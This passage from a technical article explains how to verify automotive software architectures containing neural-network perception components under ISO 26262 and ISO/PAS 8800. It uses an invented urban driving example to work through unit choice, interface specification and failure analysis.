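# Verifying automotive software architectures that contain neural networks under ISO 26262

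## What ISO 26262 requires of a software architecture, and why neural networks are difficult for it

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which means protection from harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers malfunctions such as a brake controller that stops responding or an airbag that fires without a collision. The standard adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, to vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the first edition in 2011 and the current one in 2018. Part 6 covers software, and one of its clauses covers software architecture. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines an architecture as a representation of a system's structure that shows the building blocks, their boundaries and their interfaces, and allocates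 requirements to each block.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, called weights, which an optimisation procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Vehicle developers use networks for perception, such as finding pedestrians and free road in camera images, because rules for these tasks are very hard to write. Most of the difficulty with using networks in safety-related software arises because ISO 26262 assumes that engineers write down what each component must do, build it, and then check it against what they wrote.

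### From a hazard to a software safety requirement

Development under ISO 26262 starts at the vehicle level and works down to the code. Part 10, the guidelines to the series, illustrates this with an airbag (ISO, 2018). One hazard is unintended deployment, so the safety goal, a top-level requirement, is that the airbag deploys only in a crash that calls for it. The functional safety concept then specifies the functionality needed to achieve that goal, such as a redundant function that detects a collision. The technical safety concept specifies how hardware and software will provide that functionality, here with two independent accelerometers in different orientations and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the airbag fires. Engineers derive the hardware and software safety requirements from the technical safety concept.

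The same path leads to a neural network in the following example, whose details, ratings and numbers are invented. A manufacturer develops an automated driving function that steers and brakes a car in city traffic. A neural network detects from the camera image whether the way ahead is clear.

- The hazard is that the car drives on into a path that somebody or something occupies.
- The safety goal is that the car must not enter an occupied path.
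- The functional safety concept is that the car proceeds only while it has confirmation that the path is free, and otherwise brakes.
- The technical safety concept names the parts that do this: a camera, a processor that runs the network, a second source of information about obstacles, and a brake controller.
- The software safety requirement is that the path-detection software must not report an occupied path as free at any distance up to 30 metres.

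Each safety goal has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The team assigns it by judging how severe the injuries could be, how likely people are to be exposed to the hazard, and whether anyone involved could still control the outcome. The levels run from A, the least stringent, to D. Hazards that need no ASIL are rated QM, for quality management, and ordinary quality processes suffice for them. In the urban driving example, the injuries could be fatal, the car meets pedestrians on every trip, and a person who has stopped watching the road will rarely brake in time, so suppose the team assigns ASIL D. The software safety requirements inherit this level from the goal, unless the team uses ASIL decomposition to split them between redundant elements.

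For software, an ASIL sets how much rigour developers must apply, including which design principles, analyses and tests they must use. It does not set a permitted failure rate, so a test result of 99.99% correct outputs neither meets nor fails ASIL D. The figure may be good evidence for something, but the standard has no scale for interpreting it. The integrity levels of IEC 61508, by contrast, have a probabilistic definition, which ISO gives as its main reason for using a different term in vehicles.

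### Where architectural design stands in Part 6

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) arranges software development as a V. On the left side, engineers specify the software safety requirements (Clause 6), design the architecture (Clause 7), then design and implement the units, which are the smallest parts they test on their own (Clause 8). On the right side, they verify the units (Clause 9), integrate them and verify the result (Clause 10), and test the complete embedded software (Clause 11). Engineers check the architecture against the software safety requirements before they build the units, and later check the integrated software against the architecture.

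Much of Part 6 consists of tables of methods graded by ASIL. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in the first edition. By its categories, 27 of these concern the architecture: three levels of formality in notation, seven design practices, six ways to detect errors, four ways to handle them and seven ways to verify the design. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the first edition's table on error handling, which shows how the grading works. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, in which the system carries on with reduced function after an error. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

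Developers may replace a method recommended in the tables with another if they give a rationale for why the substitute meets the underlying requirement. They may also depart from a requirement altogether if they have a rationale and evaluate it under the management rules of Part 2. A team with a neural network will use both options often, and an assessor will spend much of the review judging the quality of those rationales.

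Three terms recur wherever the standard deals with architecture.

A cascading failure occurs when the failure of one element causes another to fail. **Freedom from interference** is the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. For example, a crash of the music player must not be able to overwrite the memory of the braking software.

**Independence** is stricter. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a tool vendor's glossary, defines it as the absence of any dependent failure that could lead to such a violation. Dependent failures include both cascading and common cause failures. Two accelerometers for an airbag are independent only if neither can disable the other and no single event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, can disable both.

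A **safety mechanism** is a technical measure that detects faults or controls failures so that the system stays in or reaches a safe state. A common example is a watchdog timer that restarts a steering controller when its program stops responding.

Two programs in separate memory areas of one chip may be free from interference but not independent, because an overvoltage can destroy both. Part 1 of the standard gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift the same way, the difference stays small and the comparison detects nothing. Similarly, comparing the outputs of two neural networks would not reveal an error if both missed the same pedestrian.

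### Three causes of a wrong output

Suppose the path-detection network reports a free path while a person is standing in it. The brake controller receives the same wrong message whatever caused the error, but the cause determines which document applies and which remedy can work.

| Cause | Illustrative case | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault: a fault that occurs unpredictably during the life of a hardware part | A flipped bit in memory changes one of the network's weights | ISO 26262, with ISO/PAS 8800 for AI elements |
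| Systematic fault: a fault with a definite cause in specification, design or production, present in every copy | A programmer swaps the red and blue channels in the code that prepares the camera image | ISO 26262, with ISO/PAS 8800 for AI elements |
| Functional insufficiency: a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has malfunctioned | The network misses a person who is carrying a mattress, because its training images showed hardly anything similar | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for AI elements |

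The division follows from the scope of ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning behaviour and expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system performs when it works as designed. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024), a presentation by the head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, places the standard beside ISO/SAE 21434, which covers malicious action, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards arising from the intended behaviour. The subject of ISO 21448 is called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. If the network overlooks a person with a mattress, that is a SOTIF problem, and a team that has fully followed ISO 26262 may not have checked for it.

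Engineers can often tell the causes apart by rerunning the recorded image. They first run it on a healthy processor with intact weights. If the output is now right, the hardware was at fault. If it is still wrong, they run the image through the original trained model on a development computer. A correct output there points to a systematic fault between the model and the vehicle, in converting the weights or preparing the image. If the original model is also wrong, the error lies in what the network learned.

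The categories begin to overlap at that last point. Suppose a contractor labelled several thousand images of crouching people as empty road. The mistake has a definite cause and is present in every copy of the network, so it looks like a systematic fault, but in operation it is indistinguishable from a performance limit. Salay and colleagues list faults in the network's topology, the learning algorithm and the training set as specific to machine learning, and observe that all of them raise the rate of incorrect outputs. Since December 2024 a single document has covered both categories, which makes the borderline between them less important.

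That document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers all three causes, which it calls output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. For malfunctions, it tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262. For functional insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448 and adds a causal model of them. It also covers some functions that ISO 21448 does not. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings through sensors and processing algorithms, so an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance falls only under ISO/PAS 8800 of the two.

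### The two obstacles

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki examined why the methods of Part 6 do not carry over directly to machine learning. They described Part 6 as resting on the principle that developers who work with adequate rigour reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Confidence comes from a chain of documents and checks, in which each design step is checked against the specification above it, so nobody has to measure an error rate. They found two places where a trained model breaks this chain.

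**Lack of a complete specification.** The left side of the V assumes that a component's safety requirements are complete and that engineers can verify each refinement against them. Complete requirements are hard to write for perception tasks. "The software must not report an occupied path as free" is a clear requirement about the street, but the component receives an array of pixel values, and no one can state which arrays show an occupied path. Salay and Czarnecki note evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian" and that examples are needed for the rest.

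They argue that a training set cannot serve as the specification, even if it pairs millions of images with the right outputs, because it lists only particular cases. A specification states something about every input in a class, which may be infinite. For example, "Brake for any object wider than 30 centimetres" applies even to objects that no one has photographed, while a million labelled photographs do not entail the right output for the next one. There is also no guarantee that the photographs are representative of the streets where the car will drive.

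Enlarging the training set doesn't remove the difficulty. The network can overfit, learning details that belong only to that set. The cases that matter most for safety tend to be rare, so even a representative set contains few of them. Streets also change after training, so a fixed set becomes outdated. Using the training set to verify the network is also circular, because training adjusts the network to agree with those examples, as far as the model and learning algorithm allow. A separate test set avoids the circularity, but it is still a finite sample, and it supports a statistical estimate where the V-model expects a comparison with a specification.

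The obstacle is only partial, however. Salay and colleagues point out that a trained component has several levels of specification, some of which can meet the standard's assumption. Developers can state the top-level requirement completely and trace it to the hazard. They can specify what data to collect and verify the data against that specification, using coverage as a substitute for completeness, as ordinary software testing already does. They can also write down partial properties. For example, requiring a pedestrian to be less than nine feet tall will filter out some false detections. In a path-detection function, such a filter would reduce needless braking but would not address missed detections, which are the concern of the safety goal.

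Inspections and walkthroughs require people to read an implementation and follow its logic, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network. Formal verification and static analysis are also harder, because interpreting their results requires understanding the implementation. Salay and Czarnecki remark that this lack of interpretability would matter even without a specification. Everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer who could read a classifier's logic would notice when it was bad.

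They also estimated how much of the standard's toolbox each obstacle removes. Each method got a weight of 1 where the standard recommends it at a given ASIL and 2 where it highly recommends it. The score for that ASIL is the weight of the methods that remain applicable, divided by the weight of all methods:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here *a* is the ASIL, *m* runs over the methods of one type, *R* is the weight, and *C* is 1 if the method is still applicable and 0 otherwise. The scores were averaged over the four ASILs.

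| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, implementation not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

A perception network meets both conditions at once, a case the table does not cover. A method must work under both to remain usable, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can remain, by weight. These figures call for some caution because they rest on the two researchers' own judgement of which methods apply, they concern the tables of the first edition, and the weight of a recommendation does not measure the confidence that a method provides. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Nearly all of the testing methods still apply when a network is opaque, but most verification by reading and reasoning does not.

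Neural networks can also make it difficult to divide software into units. Developers can train a single network end to end, from raw sensor data to steering commands, without separate components for lane detection or path planning. Salay and colleagues argue that such a system no longer has units in the ordinary sense. Parts of the trained network may seem to have distinct functions, but this structure emerges in training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. They recommend that ISO not encourage end-to-end training, and assume instead that networks will implement individual units and conventional code will connect them. The urban driving example follows that assumption.

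They also judged that, at a high ASIL, developers are unlikely ever to bring a network's error rate down to an acceptable level by improving the training set alone. They therefore advised ISO to require fault tolerance, such as redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, or a safety envelope that limits the network to behaviours known to be safe. If they are right, a large share of the safety argument has to rest on the architecture around the network rather than on the network itself.

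### What is in force, and what is coming

The current edition of Part 6 was published in December 2018. ISO confirmed it on 6 November 2024, but its catalogue now marks it "to be revised". Nothing in Part 6's table of contents is specific to machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800 is used alongside ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full International Standard, and ISO has already marked it for revision. One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another covers how to identify software units within systems built on neural networks. It has no table of methods that would make a network fit for ASIL D. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed process or product requirements that would ensure acceptably low risk, given the range of applications and the pace of the technology. Instead, the specification helps developers write an assurance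 argument for each project, in which they claim that their AI system is safe enough and assemble the evidence. Hazard analysis is still done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

A more general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, or ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries. It lists the missing a priori specification among the problems of verification, which suggests that the Waterloo analysis was no local complaint. Its main addition is a way to sort uses of AI by their bearing on safety:

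- Level A1 is AI inside a safety-related system, where it can take decisions automatically. The path-detection network belongs here.
- Level A2 is AI inside such a system without automated decisions, for instance for diagnosis.
- Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that developers use only while they build the system.
- Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act.
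- Level D is AI with no effect on the safety function, owing to sufficient segregation. A voice assistant behind a hypervisor, a layer of software that keeps programs apart, could qualify.

A second axis classifies the technology itself. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. According to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 may be enough for such AI. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts much of the report's framework to vehicles but does not explicitly use the framework's levels and classes. A vehicle project can therefore use the levels and classes for an initial classification and ISO/PAS 8800 for detailed guidance.

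A third edition of ISO 26262 is at an early stage of preparation. According to the German standards institute's project entry, DIN's *Road vehicles*, work on the new Part 6 began on 21 October 2024 and the part is a working draft. The newest dated official record is the Serbian standards institute's entry for the vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, which shows that the comment period on working draft 1.2 closed on 3 March 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is at the same stage. None of these entries gives a publication date.

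The forecast publication dates for the new edition of ISO 26262 come from companies, and they have slipped. In January 2024 Ward expected publication in the fourth quarter of 2027, subject to change, and UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave "sometime in 2027". By July 2026 Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* forecast a draft international standard in the fourth quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The later forecast fits better with the fact that some parts were still working drafts in 2026. UL Solutions also expected the new edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and add guidance on training data, but it wrote this before work on Part 6 had formally begun. A team designing a vehicle architecture now has to work from the 2018 text and, with the help of ISO/PAS 8800, develop its own justification wherever a neural network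 does not fit that text.

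## Describing the architecture: components, units and interfaces

An architectural design under Part 6 has a static view, which records the software's structure, and a dynamic view, which records its behaviour at runtime. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes how integration tests later check the static and dynamic interactions between the parts. A connection missing from the design will therefore probably not be tested.

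It is hard to show that an architecture is complete when one of its components is a neural network. The 2019 literature review *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* sorted published methods by stage of the IEC 61508 software lifecycle. For the architecture stage, it lists one approach to checking correctness and none to checking completeness. Unless newer work has filled that gap, a team has to argue for completeness through ordinary design review.

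### The urban driving example in detail

The urban driving function has six software components between its sensors and its brake controller. All details and figures are again invented.

| Component | Reads | Writes | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Raw camera image | Resized, normalised image, or a rejection | ISO 26262 |
| Detection network | Normalised image, weights | Candidate boxes with scores | ISO/PAS 8800 |
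| Post-processing | Candidate boxes, camera position | List of objects with distances | ISO 26262 |
| Lidar free-space check | Laser distance measurements | Distance to the nearest obstacle in the path | ISO 26262 |
| Arbiter | Object list, lidar result, planned path | Path status: free, occupied or unknown | ISO 26262 |
| Planner | Path status | Speed and steering requests | ISO 26262 |

The arbiter reports "free" only if the object list shows nothing in the planned path, the lidar check has found no obstacle there, and both results are recent. The planner brakes unless the arbiter reports "free". The requirement not to report an occupied path as free is rated ASIL D, and until the team splits it, every component that can contribute to a false "free" inherits that level.

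The lidar check contains no machine learning, in line with Salay and Czarnecki's proposed rule that engineers should program any safety requirement they can completely specify. Their examples are "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", which nobody can completely specify, and "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which conventional signal processing of lidar or radar data can meet. The obstacle requirement is also stronger, because every pedestrian is an obstacle. The lidar check may still miss a pedestrian in heavy rain if a dark coat returns too little laser light.

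### The static view

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains the ISO/PAS 8800 division that the last column of the table follows. An AI system contains one or more AI components. A component can be a pre- or post-processing step or an AI model, which makes inferences, such as a trained network with its weights. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a whole and to the models in it. Processing steps that do not use AI stay under ISO 26262, even inside the AI system. In the example, pre-processing, network and post-processing together form the AI system, which the rest of this section calls the detector, and only the network is a model.

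Some data stored in ordinary code are derived from the network's training data. For example, pre-processing usually subtracts an average brightness that the developers calculated from the training images. If a team retrains the network and forgets to update this constant, the new network will receive incorrectly normalized images. The static view should therefore list such constants with the weights.

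The design should record the number of weights, their numerical format, memory region, version and check value, and which component may write them. For example, 7 million 8-bit weights would occupy about 7 megabytes, in a region that only the start-up loader may write. The design should also name the trained model the weights came from, because converting a model for the vehicle's processor can change its results.

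Interfaces need special care where components communicate through named channels, because any component can subscribe to a channel without a change to the sender. *Technical Report* (2022) presents a four-level hierarchical model of Apollo, an open-source driving system with more than 500,000 lines of C++ code. Apollo's planning component subscribes to channels for predictions, chassis data and the vehicle's position. The model's elements were recovered from the code by hand. Under ISO 26262, the architect instead specifies the permitted connections first, and a reviewer can then search the code for subscriptions that the design does not contain.

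Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, would also include the recording, collection and labelling of training data in the architectural design, a step they consider typically neglected. In their illustrative lane-detection project, an analysis of two supposedly independent sets of labels finds that the second is the first shifted by a constant offset, which a diagram of the on-board software would not have revealed.

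### The dynamic view

The dynamic view specifies execution order, timing, operating modes and the flow of data. One cycle of the example runs as follows:

- At 0 ms the camera exposes an image, which reaches memory at 15 ms.
- Pre-processing finishes at 20 ms, the network at 45 ms and post-processing at 50 ms.
- At 52 ms the arbiter combines the object list with the newest lidar result.
- The planner finishes by 60 ms.

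The camera takes a new image every 50 ms, before the planner has finished with the previous one. The design has to specify which buffer holds which image, or a new image could overwrite data that another component is still reading. The lidar completes a scan every 100 ms, so the camera and lidar results may show the street at moments up to roughly 100 ms apart. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in that time.

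A timing requirement from Radlak and colleagues' lane-detection project shows how easily such details are overlooked. The camera's control unit receives 30 images a second, or one every 33 ms, and passes on processed data every 10 ms. Read literally, this means the receiver gets data from each image three or four times. The repetition is harmless if each message contains the time of exposure, but otherwise the receiver could mistake repeats of one detection for several confirmations.

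The example has three modes: start-up, driving and update. During start-up, the loader copies the weights into memory and verifies their check value, and the arbiter reports "unknown". While the car is driving, nothing may write to the weights. An update replaces the weights and their constants, and is possible only while the car is parked.

### Choosing the software unit

Part 6 requires tests of every software unit, so what those tests can establish depends on the choice of unit. The first edition, as reproduced by Salay and Czarnecki, requires a unit's specification to describe its functional behaviour and internal design in enough detail for implementation. Mohseni and colleagues add that the tests must achieve complete statement coverage, branch coverage or modified condition/decision coverage, depending on the integrity level. Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing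 that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Radlak and colleagues report a proposal by Henriksson and colleagues to treat the whole machine-learning component as one software unit. This keeps traceability short, because the safety requirement leads to the network and the network leads to its test data. But structural coverage loses its meaning, because a typical detection network executes the same operations for every image, and a single photograph of an empty car park can cover nearly all of its code. Substitute measures include neuron coverage, the share of the network's artificial neurons that a test set activates, but a high value does not show that the network recognises a crouching child. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) has a clause on coverage measures for neural networks.

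Radlak and colleagues reject the proposal because they think development of the network has to start with the vehicle function. If it starts at the software level, the hardware may already be fixed, and two diverse networks might need two accelerators that nobody planned for. This is a good reason to involve machine-learning engineers early, but it does not determine where the unit boundary should lie, because a team can plan the hardware at vehicle level and still test the network as one unit.

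A layer is a group of neurons that transforms one array of numbers into the next. Testers can check whether it computes the right array from its input and weights, but they derive the expected result from those same weights, so a badly trained layer would also pass. No safety requirement traces to a particular layer. Retraining normally changes many layers, so if each layer were a unit, the team would have to revise dozens of unit records, none of which would show how well the network detects pedestrians.

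**An operator in the inference library.** Layers are built from a small set of operators, and each has a complete mathematical specification. For a simple two-dimensional convolution it is:

y[o, i, j] = b[o] + Σ w[o, c, u, v] · x[c, i + u, j + v]

Here *x* is the input array, *w* the weights, *b* an offset for each output channel *o*, and the sum runs over the input channels *c* and the positions *u* and *v* inside a small window. Programmers can implement this formula, test it at the edges of the image and at the limits of the number format, and measure coverage in the usual way. The same code may serve fifty layers, so one error can affect all of them, as well as two networks that were meant to back each other up. Radlak and colleagues give a systematic fault in the shared code of a common layer as an example of insufficient diversity. Tests of the operator do not show whether the network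 recognises a person, since a perfect convolution with poor weights gives poor detections.

The architecture can treat the inference engine as a software unit and the network's weights as data. The inference engine is the program that reads the description of the network and calls the operators in order. Part 6 of ISO 26262 already includes requirements for configurable software, and carmakers have long loaded engine-control maps into finished code as calibration data. Retraining the network similarly produces a new data file and leaves the tested program unchanged. However, the network's learned behaviour may go unverified if engineers test the code and regard the weights as only data. They cannot inspect 7 million weights by plotting them against axes, as they can with an engine-control map.

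A combination works best for the example. The operators and the engine are conventional units at ASIL D, and the network, including its layer structure and weights, is a further unit. As Salay and Czarnecki recommend, the network's specification combines the partial properties that engineers can write down with requirements on its data. Engineers then trace the safety requirement to the detection requirements, the datasets and the test results, and they trace the requirement to execute the network correctly to the engine, the operators and their unit tests. A useful rule from Radlak and colleagues is that the network's unit design ends with a frozen model, including its weights, which nobody changes during unit testing.

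USCAR, the American carmakers' research organisation, separates the two lines similarly in its guideline for documenting deep-learning components, which has different headings for verifying the model and verifying the code generated for the vehicle. The combination also reflects a shift in the focus of safety work from the implementation to data and tools, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) attributes to ISO/PAS 8800.

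ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the choice of unit in Annex F, "Identification of software units within NN-based systems" (pages 144 to 146). The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. The draft that ISO issued in August 2024 has a related subclause in Annex G, on identifying software units within AI architectures, and another in Annex C, on tailoring Part 6 to machine learning. ISO previews only the headings of the annexes, so a team should buy the full text and check its choice against it before citing Annex F in support.

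### The design principles of Table 3

Table 3 of the 2018 edition lists nine principles for software architecture, while Salay and Czarnecki counted seven design practices in the first edition. Their analysis of Clause 7 covers only fault tolerance, so it does not assess how the principles apply to a neural network. The interpretation below is an engineering judgement and paraphrases the names of the principles. The standard contains their exact wording and grading by ASIL.

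| Principle | The network's layers | The software around them |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate hierarchy | In form only: the designer groups layers into blocks, but training determines what each block does | Applies |
| Limited size and complexity | Not in the intended sense, which is that a reviewer can grasp each part. Limiting the kinds of operator helps the engine | Applies |
| Limited interfaces | Does not apply: layers exchange thousands of numbers that have no individual names or meanings | Applies, including to the network's outer interface |
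| Strong cohesion | Does not apply to a single layer. The network as a whole is cohesive if it has one task | Applies |
| Loose coupling | Fails: training adjusts the layers to one another, so nobody can replace one alone | Applies |
| Appropriate scheduling | Applies only if the engine can pause between layers to let urgent tasks run | Applies |
| Limited use of interrupts | Does not apply | Applies to the camera driver and the accelerator's completion signals |
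| Spatial isolation | Does not apply between layers, which pass data through common memory | Applies, with the weights in protected memory |
| Management of shared resources | A matter for the engine, which reuses buffers from layer to layer | Applies to the accelerator, memory and data bus |

All nine apply to the surrounding software, but hardly any usefully constrain the layers. A network can be easier to schedule than conventional code because it performs a fixed number of operations per image, so its execution time varies little if nothing else competes for memory. The post-processing time is less predictable because this step compares overlapping boxes, and a crowded crossing produces many of them. In the example, a limit on the number of candidate boxes keeps post-processing within its 5 ms, and the software must report when it reaches that limit.

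Mohseni and colleagues suggest splitting a learned component into smaller algorithms with smaller tasks to recover some hierarchy and cohesion. For example, one network could find objects and another could classify them. Each would have its own requirement, test data and an interface that people can inspect. This design would take more computing time, and an object the first network misses may never reach the second.

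### Whether a layer diagram is an architectural design

A developer might offer the diagram of the network's layers as its architectural design. The case for this is better than it first appears. The diagram shows building blocks, boundaries and interfaces, and it gives the exact size of every array that passes between blocks. Few conventional diagrams are so precise, since a tool can generate the running program from this one and the weights. Its structure can even help to meet a requirement. If a person moves ten pixels to the right in an image, the detected box should move with them. Salay and Czarnecki express such a property as an equivariant:

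F(g(I)) = g′(F(I))

Here *F* is the network, *I* an image, *g* the shift of the image and *g′* the matching shift of the output. Convolutional layers largely have this property by construction, although image borders and reductions in resolution disturb it. An engineer who chooses convolutional layers for this property has allocated a requirement to part of the network.

ISO's definition of an architecture includes the allocation of requirements to each block, but nobody can say which layer of a neural network is responsible for detecting wheelchairs. Researchers can sometimes find out what a network has learned after training. Mohseni and colleagues cite work that used a visualisation method to show that a network trained to steer a car had learned the patterns of lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. But such a finding applies to one trained network and comes too late to guide the design.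 Mohseni and colleagues add that nobody has proved these methods complete enough to provide traceability, and that in practice designers use them to improve networks, not to support safety assessments.

Salay and Czarnecki treat the layer diagram as a semi-formal notation for unit design, which resolves most of the dispute. The diagram belongs in the documentation as the network's internal design. The architectural design in the example consists of the six components, their connections and the requirements allocated to them. An assessor who receives only a layer diagram should ask for the architectural design as well.

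### An interface specification for the detector

Salay and Czarnecki define a partial specification by a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the result:

for every input I: if I satisfies *pre*, then (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*

For the input part of an interface specification, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes the semantic input space, which is the streets and conditions in which the vehicle operates, from the syntactic input space, which is the format and resolution of the data. Software can check the format completely, but it can only estimate whether an image comes from the intended conditions. In the paper's example of a road-sign detector, pre-processing may reject an image that is too dark, too noisy or damaged by dead pixels, and the rejection can trigger a safe-state mechanism in the surrounding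 system.

The detector in the urban driving example sends one message per image, with the following illustrative values.

| Field | Type and range | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Input: image | 1920 × 1080 pixels, three colours, values 0–255 | The detector rejects any other format |
| Input: exposure time | Microseconds on the vehicle's common clock | Later than for the previous image, at most 30 ms old on arrival |
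| Input: frame counter | 0–65,535, then 0 again | Rises by 1 with each image |
| Output: exposure time, frame counter | As for the input | Same values as the image in which the detector found the objects |
| Output: validity | 0 not written, 1 valid, 2 image rejected, 3 no image, 4 internal error | The arbiter uses the objects only if the value is 1 |
| Output: object count | 0–64 | Equals the number of entries in the list |
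| Output: overflow | 0 or 1 | 1 if the detector found more objects than it could process or list; the arbiter then reports "unknown" |
| Output: model version | 32-bit number | Matches the version released for this vehicle |
| Each object: box | Horizontal 0–1,919, vertical 0–1,079 | Left edge before right edge, top before bottom |
| Each object: distance | 0.0–100.0 metres | Measured to the object's nearest point |
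| Each object: class | Pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle, other | The arbiter never discards an object because of its class |

An empty list is the most dangerous message because it may mean either that the detector examined the image and found nobody, or that it never ran. The validity value 0 therefore means "not written", so that memory still containing only zeros cannot be mistaken for a clear road. Hawkins notes that the object database in his example has finite capacity, so the software has to merge or discard objects. The overflow flag signals to the arbiter that this has happened.

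Salay and Czarnecki allow an object's classification to be treated with less rigour than its position if only the position matters for safety. This could apply to the class field in the example, because the car stops for any object in its path and a wrong class is therefore not dangerous. However, the post-processing must also ignore the class when it decides which boxes to keep. Many detectors drop a box whose best class score is low, so a classification error can remove a pedestrian from the list. Hawkins' sign detector would need full rigour for classification, since the meaning of a road sign depends on its class.

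Skoglund and colleagues analyse a network that estimates battery charge as if it were a sensor, with a sensor's typical failure modes: values out of range, constant offsets, oscillation, and signals stuck at a plausible value. Range checks find only the first. The frame counter reveals when a detector repeats an old message. Neither check would catch a camera that sends the same picture with a new time stamp, so pre-processing also rejects any image that is bit-for-bit identical to the previous one, since sensor noise makes two genuine images differ.

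Post-processing code can guarantee every range in the table, but it cannot guarantee that the boxes are right, and even an empty list satisfies all the ranges. The specification therefore also needs performance requirements. Hawkins requires correct detection of stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, with a position error of at most 1.2 metres. His requirement on false detections, that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", is ambiguous. It could mean that at least 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false detections, or that the component must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence. The first reading fits the context, but the wording should make the intended meaning clear to a tester.

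Finally, the specification defines what happens when input is missing:

- If no new image has arrived 70 ms after the previous one, the detector sends a message with validity 3, an object count of 0 and the last exposure time. It never sends the previous objects again as new.
- The arbiter may keep using the last valid list until its exposure time is 150 ms old, and subtracts the distance the car has travelled from each object's distance. At 50 km/h this correction reaches 2.1 metres.
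- After 150 ms the arbiter reports "unknown" and the planner brakes. It normally receives a list about 50 ms after exposure, so the function tolerates one missing image but not two in a row.
- The arbiter measures the 150 ms with its own timer, so the limit also applies if the detector has stopped and sends nothing.
- After an interruption, the arbiter reports "free" again only once it has received three valid messages with consecutive frame counters.

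## Analysing failures and allocating safety requirements

The interface specification defines what the detector must deliver, and a failure analysis examines how that output can go wrong. A common technique is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers apply a fixed list of guide words to each output and trace the consequences. Five guide words are enough for the detector: missing, spurious, wrong, late and frozen.

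This technique long predates automated driving, but it still works for neural networks. Salay and colleagues conclude that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis applies, because faults specific to machine learning show up as incorrect outputs, as most software faults do. Some faults that look specific to neural networks, such as a neuron randomly changing its connections, are ordinary faults in the software that runs the network.

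Hawkins derives the requirements for his stop-sign detector from three failures: missing a sign, reporting one that isn't there, and reporting one in the wrong place. He leaves computing platform faults to other analyses. The table below includes them because a list of detected signs that arrives late or stops updating can be as dangerous as an incomplete one.

| Guide word | Possible causes | Effect on the vehicle | Mechanism needed |
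|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: the list omits a person in the path | Few similar training images; post-processing drops a low-scoring box; a flipped bit changes a weight | The arbiter may report "free", and the car drives on | A second source of information about obstacles, here the lidar check |
| Spurious: the list contains an object that does not exist | A reflection; a poster of a person | The car brakes without cause, and the car behind may hit it | A limit on false detections; confirmation over several images |
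| Wrong: the position or distance is incorrect | The car's nose dips under braking; the camera has moved in its mount | The arbiter places a person outside the path or too far away | Comparison with the lidar distance; correction for the car's pitch; a margin around the path |
| Late: the list arrives after its deadline | Another program occupies the accelerator; the scene is crowded | Objects are closer than the list indicates | Exposure time in each message; the arbiter's 150 ms limit |
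| Frozen: the detector repeats an old list | The camera repeats a picture; the network stops and leaves old results in memory | The list omits a person who has just stepped into the road | Frame counter; rejection of identical images; erasing the output memory before each run |

The frozen case shows why the team should trace each cause through the design. Suppose the network stops but post-processing keeps running. Post-processing then reads the old boxes from memory, adds the frame counter of the newest image and sends a message that passes every check in the interface specification. Erasing the output memory before each run prevents this.

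The distance can also be wrong when the network has no defect. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and post-processing calculates distance from the angle to a person's feet, a person at 30 metres appears to be at 37 when the vehicle's nose dips by half a degree. The requirement covers the path up to 30 metres, so the arbiter could report that stretch as free.

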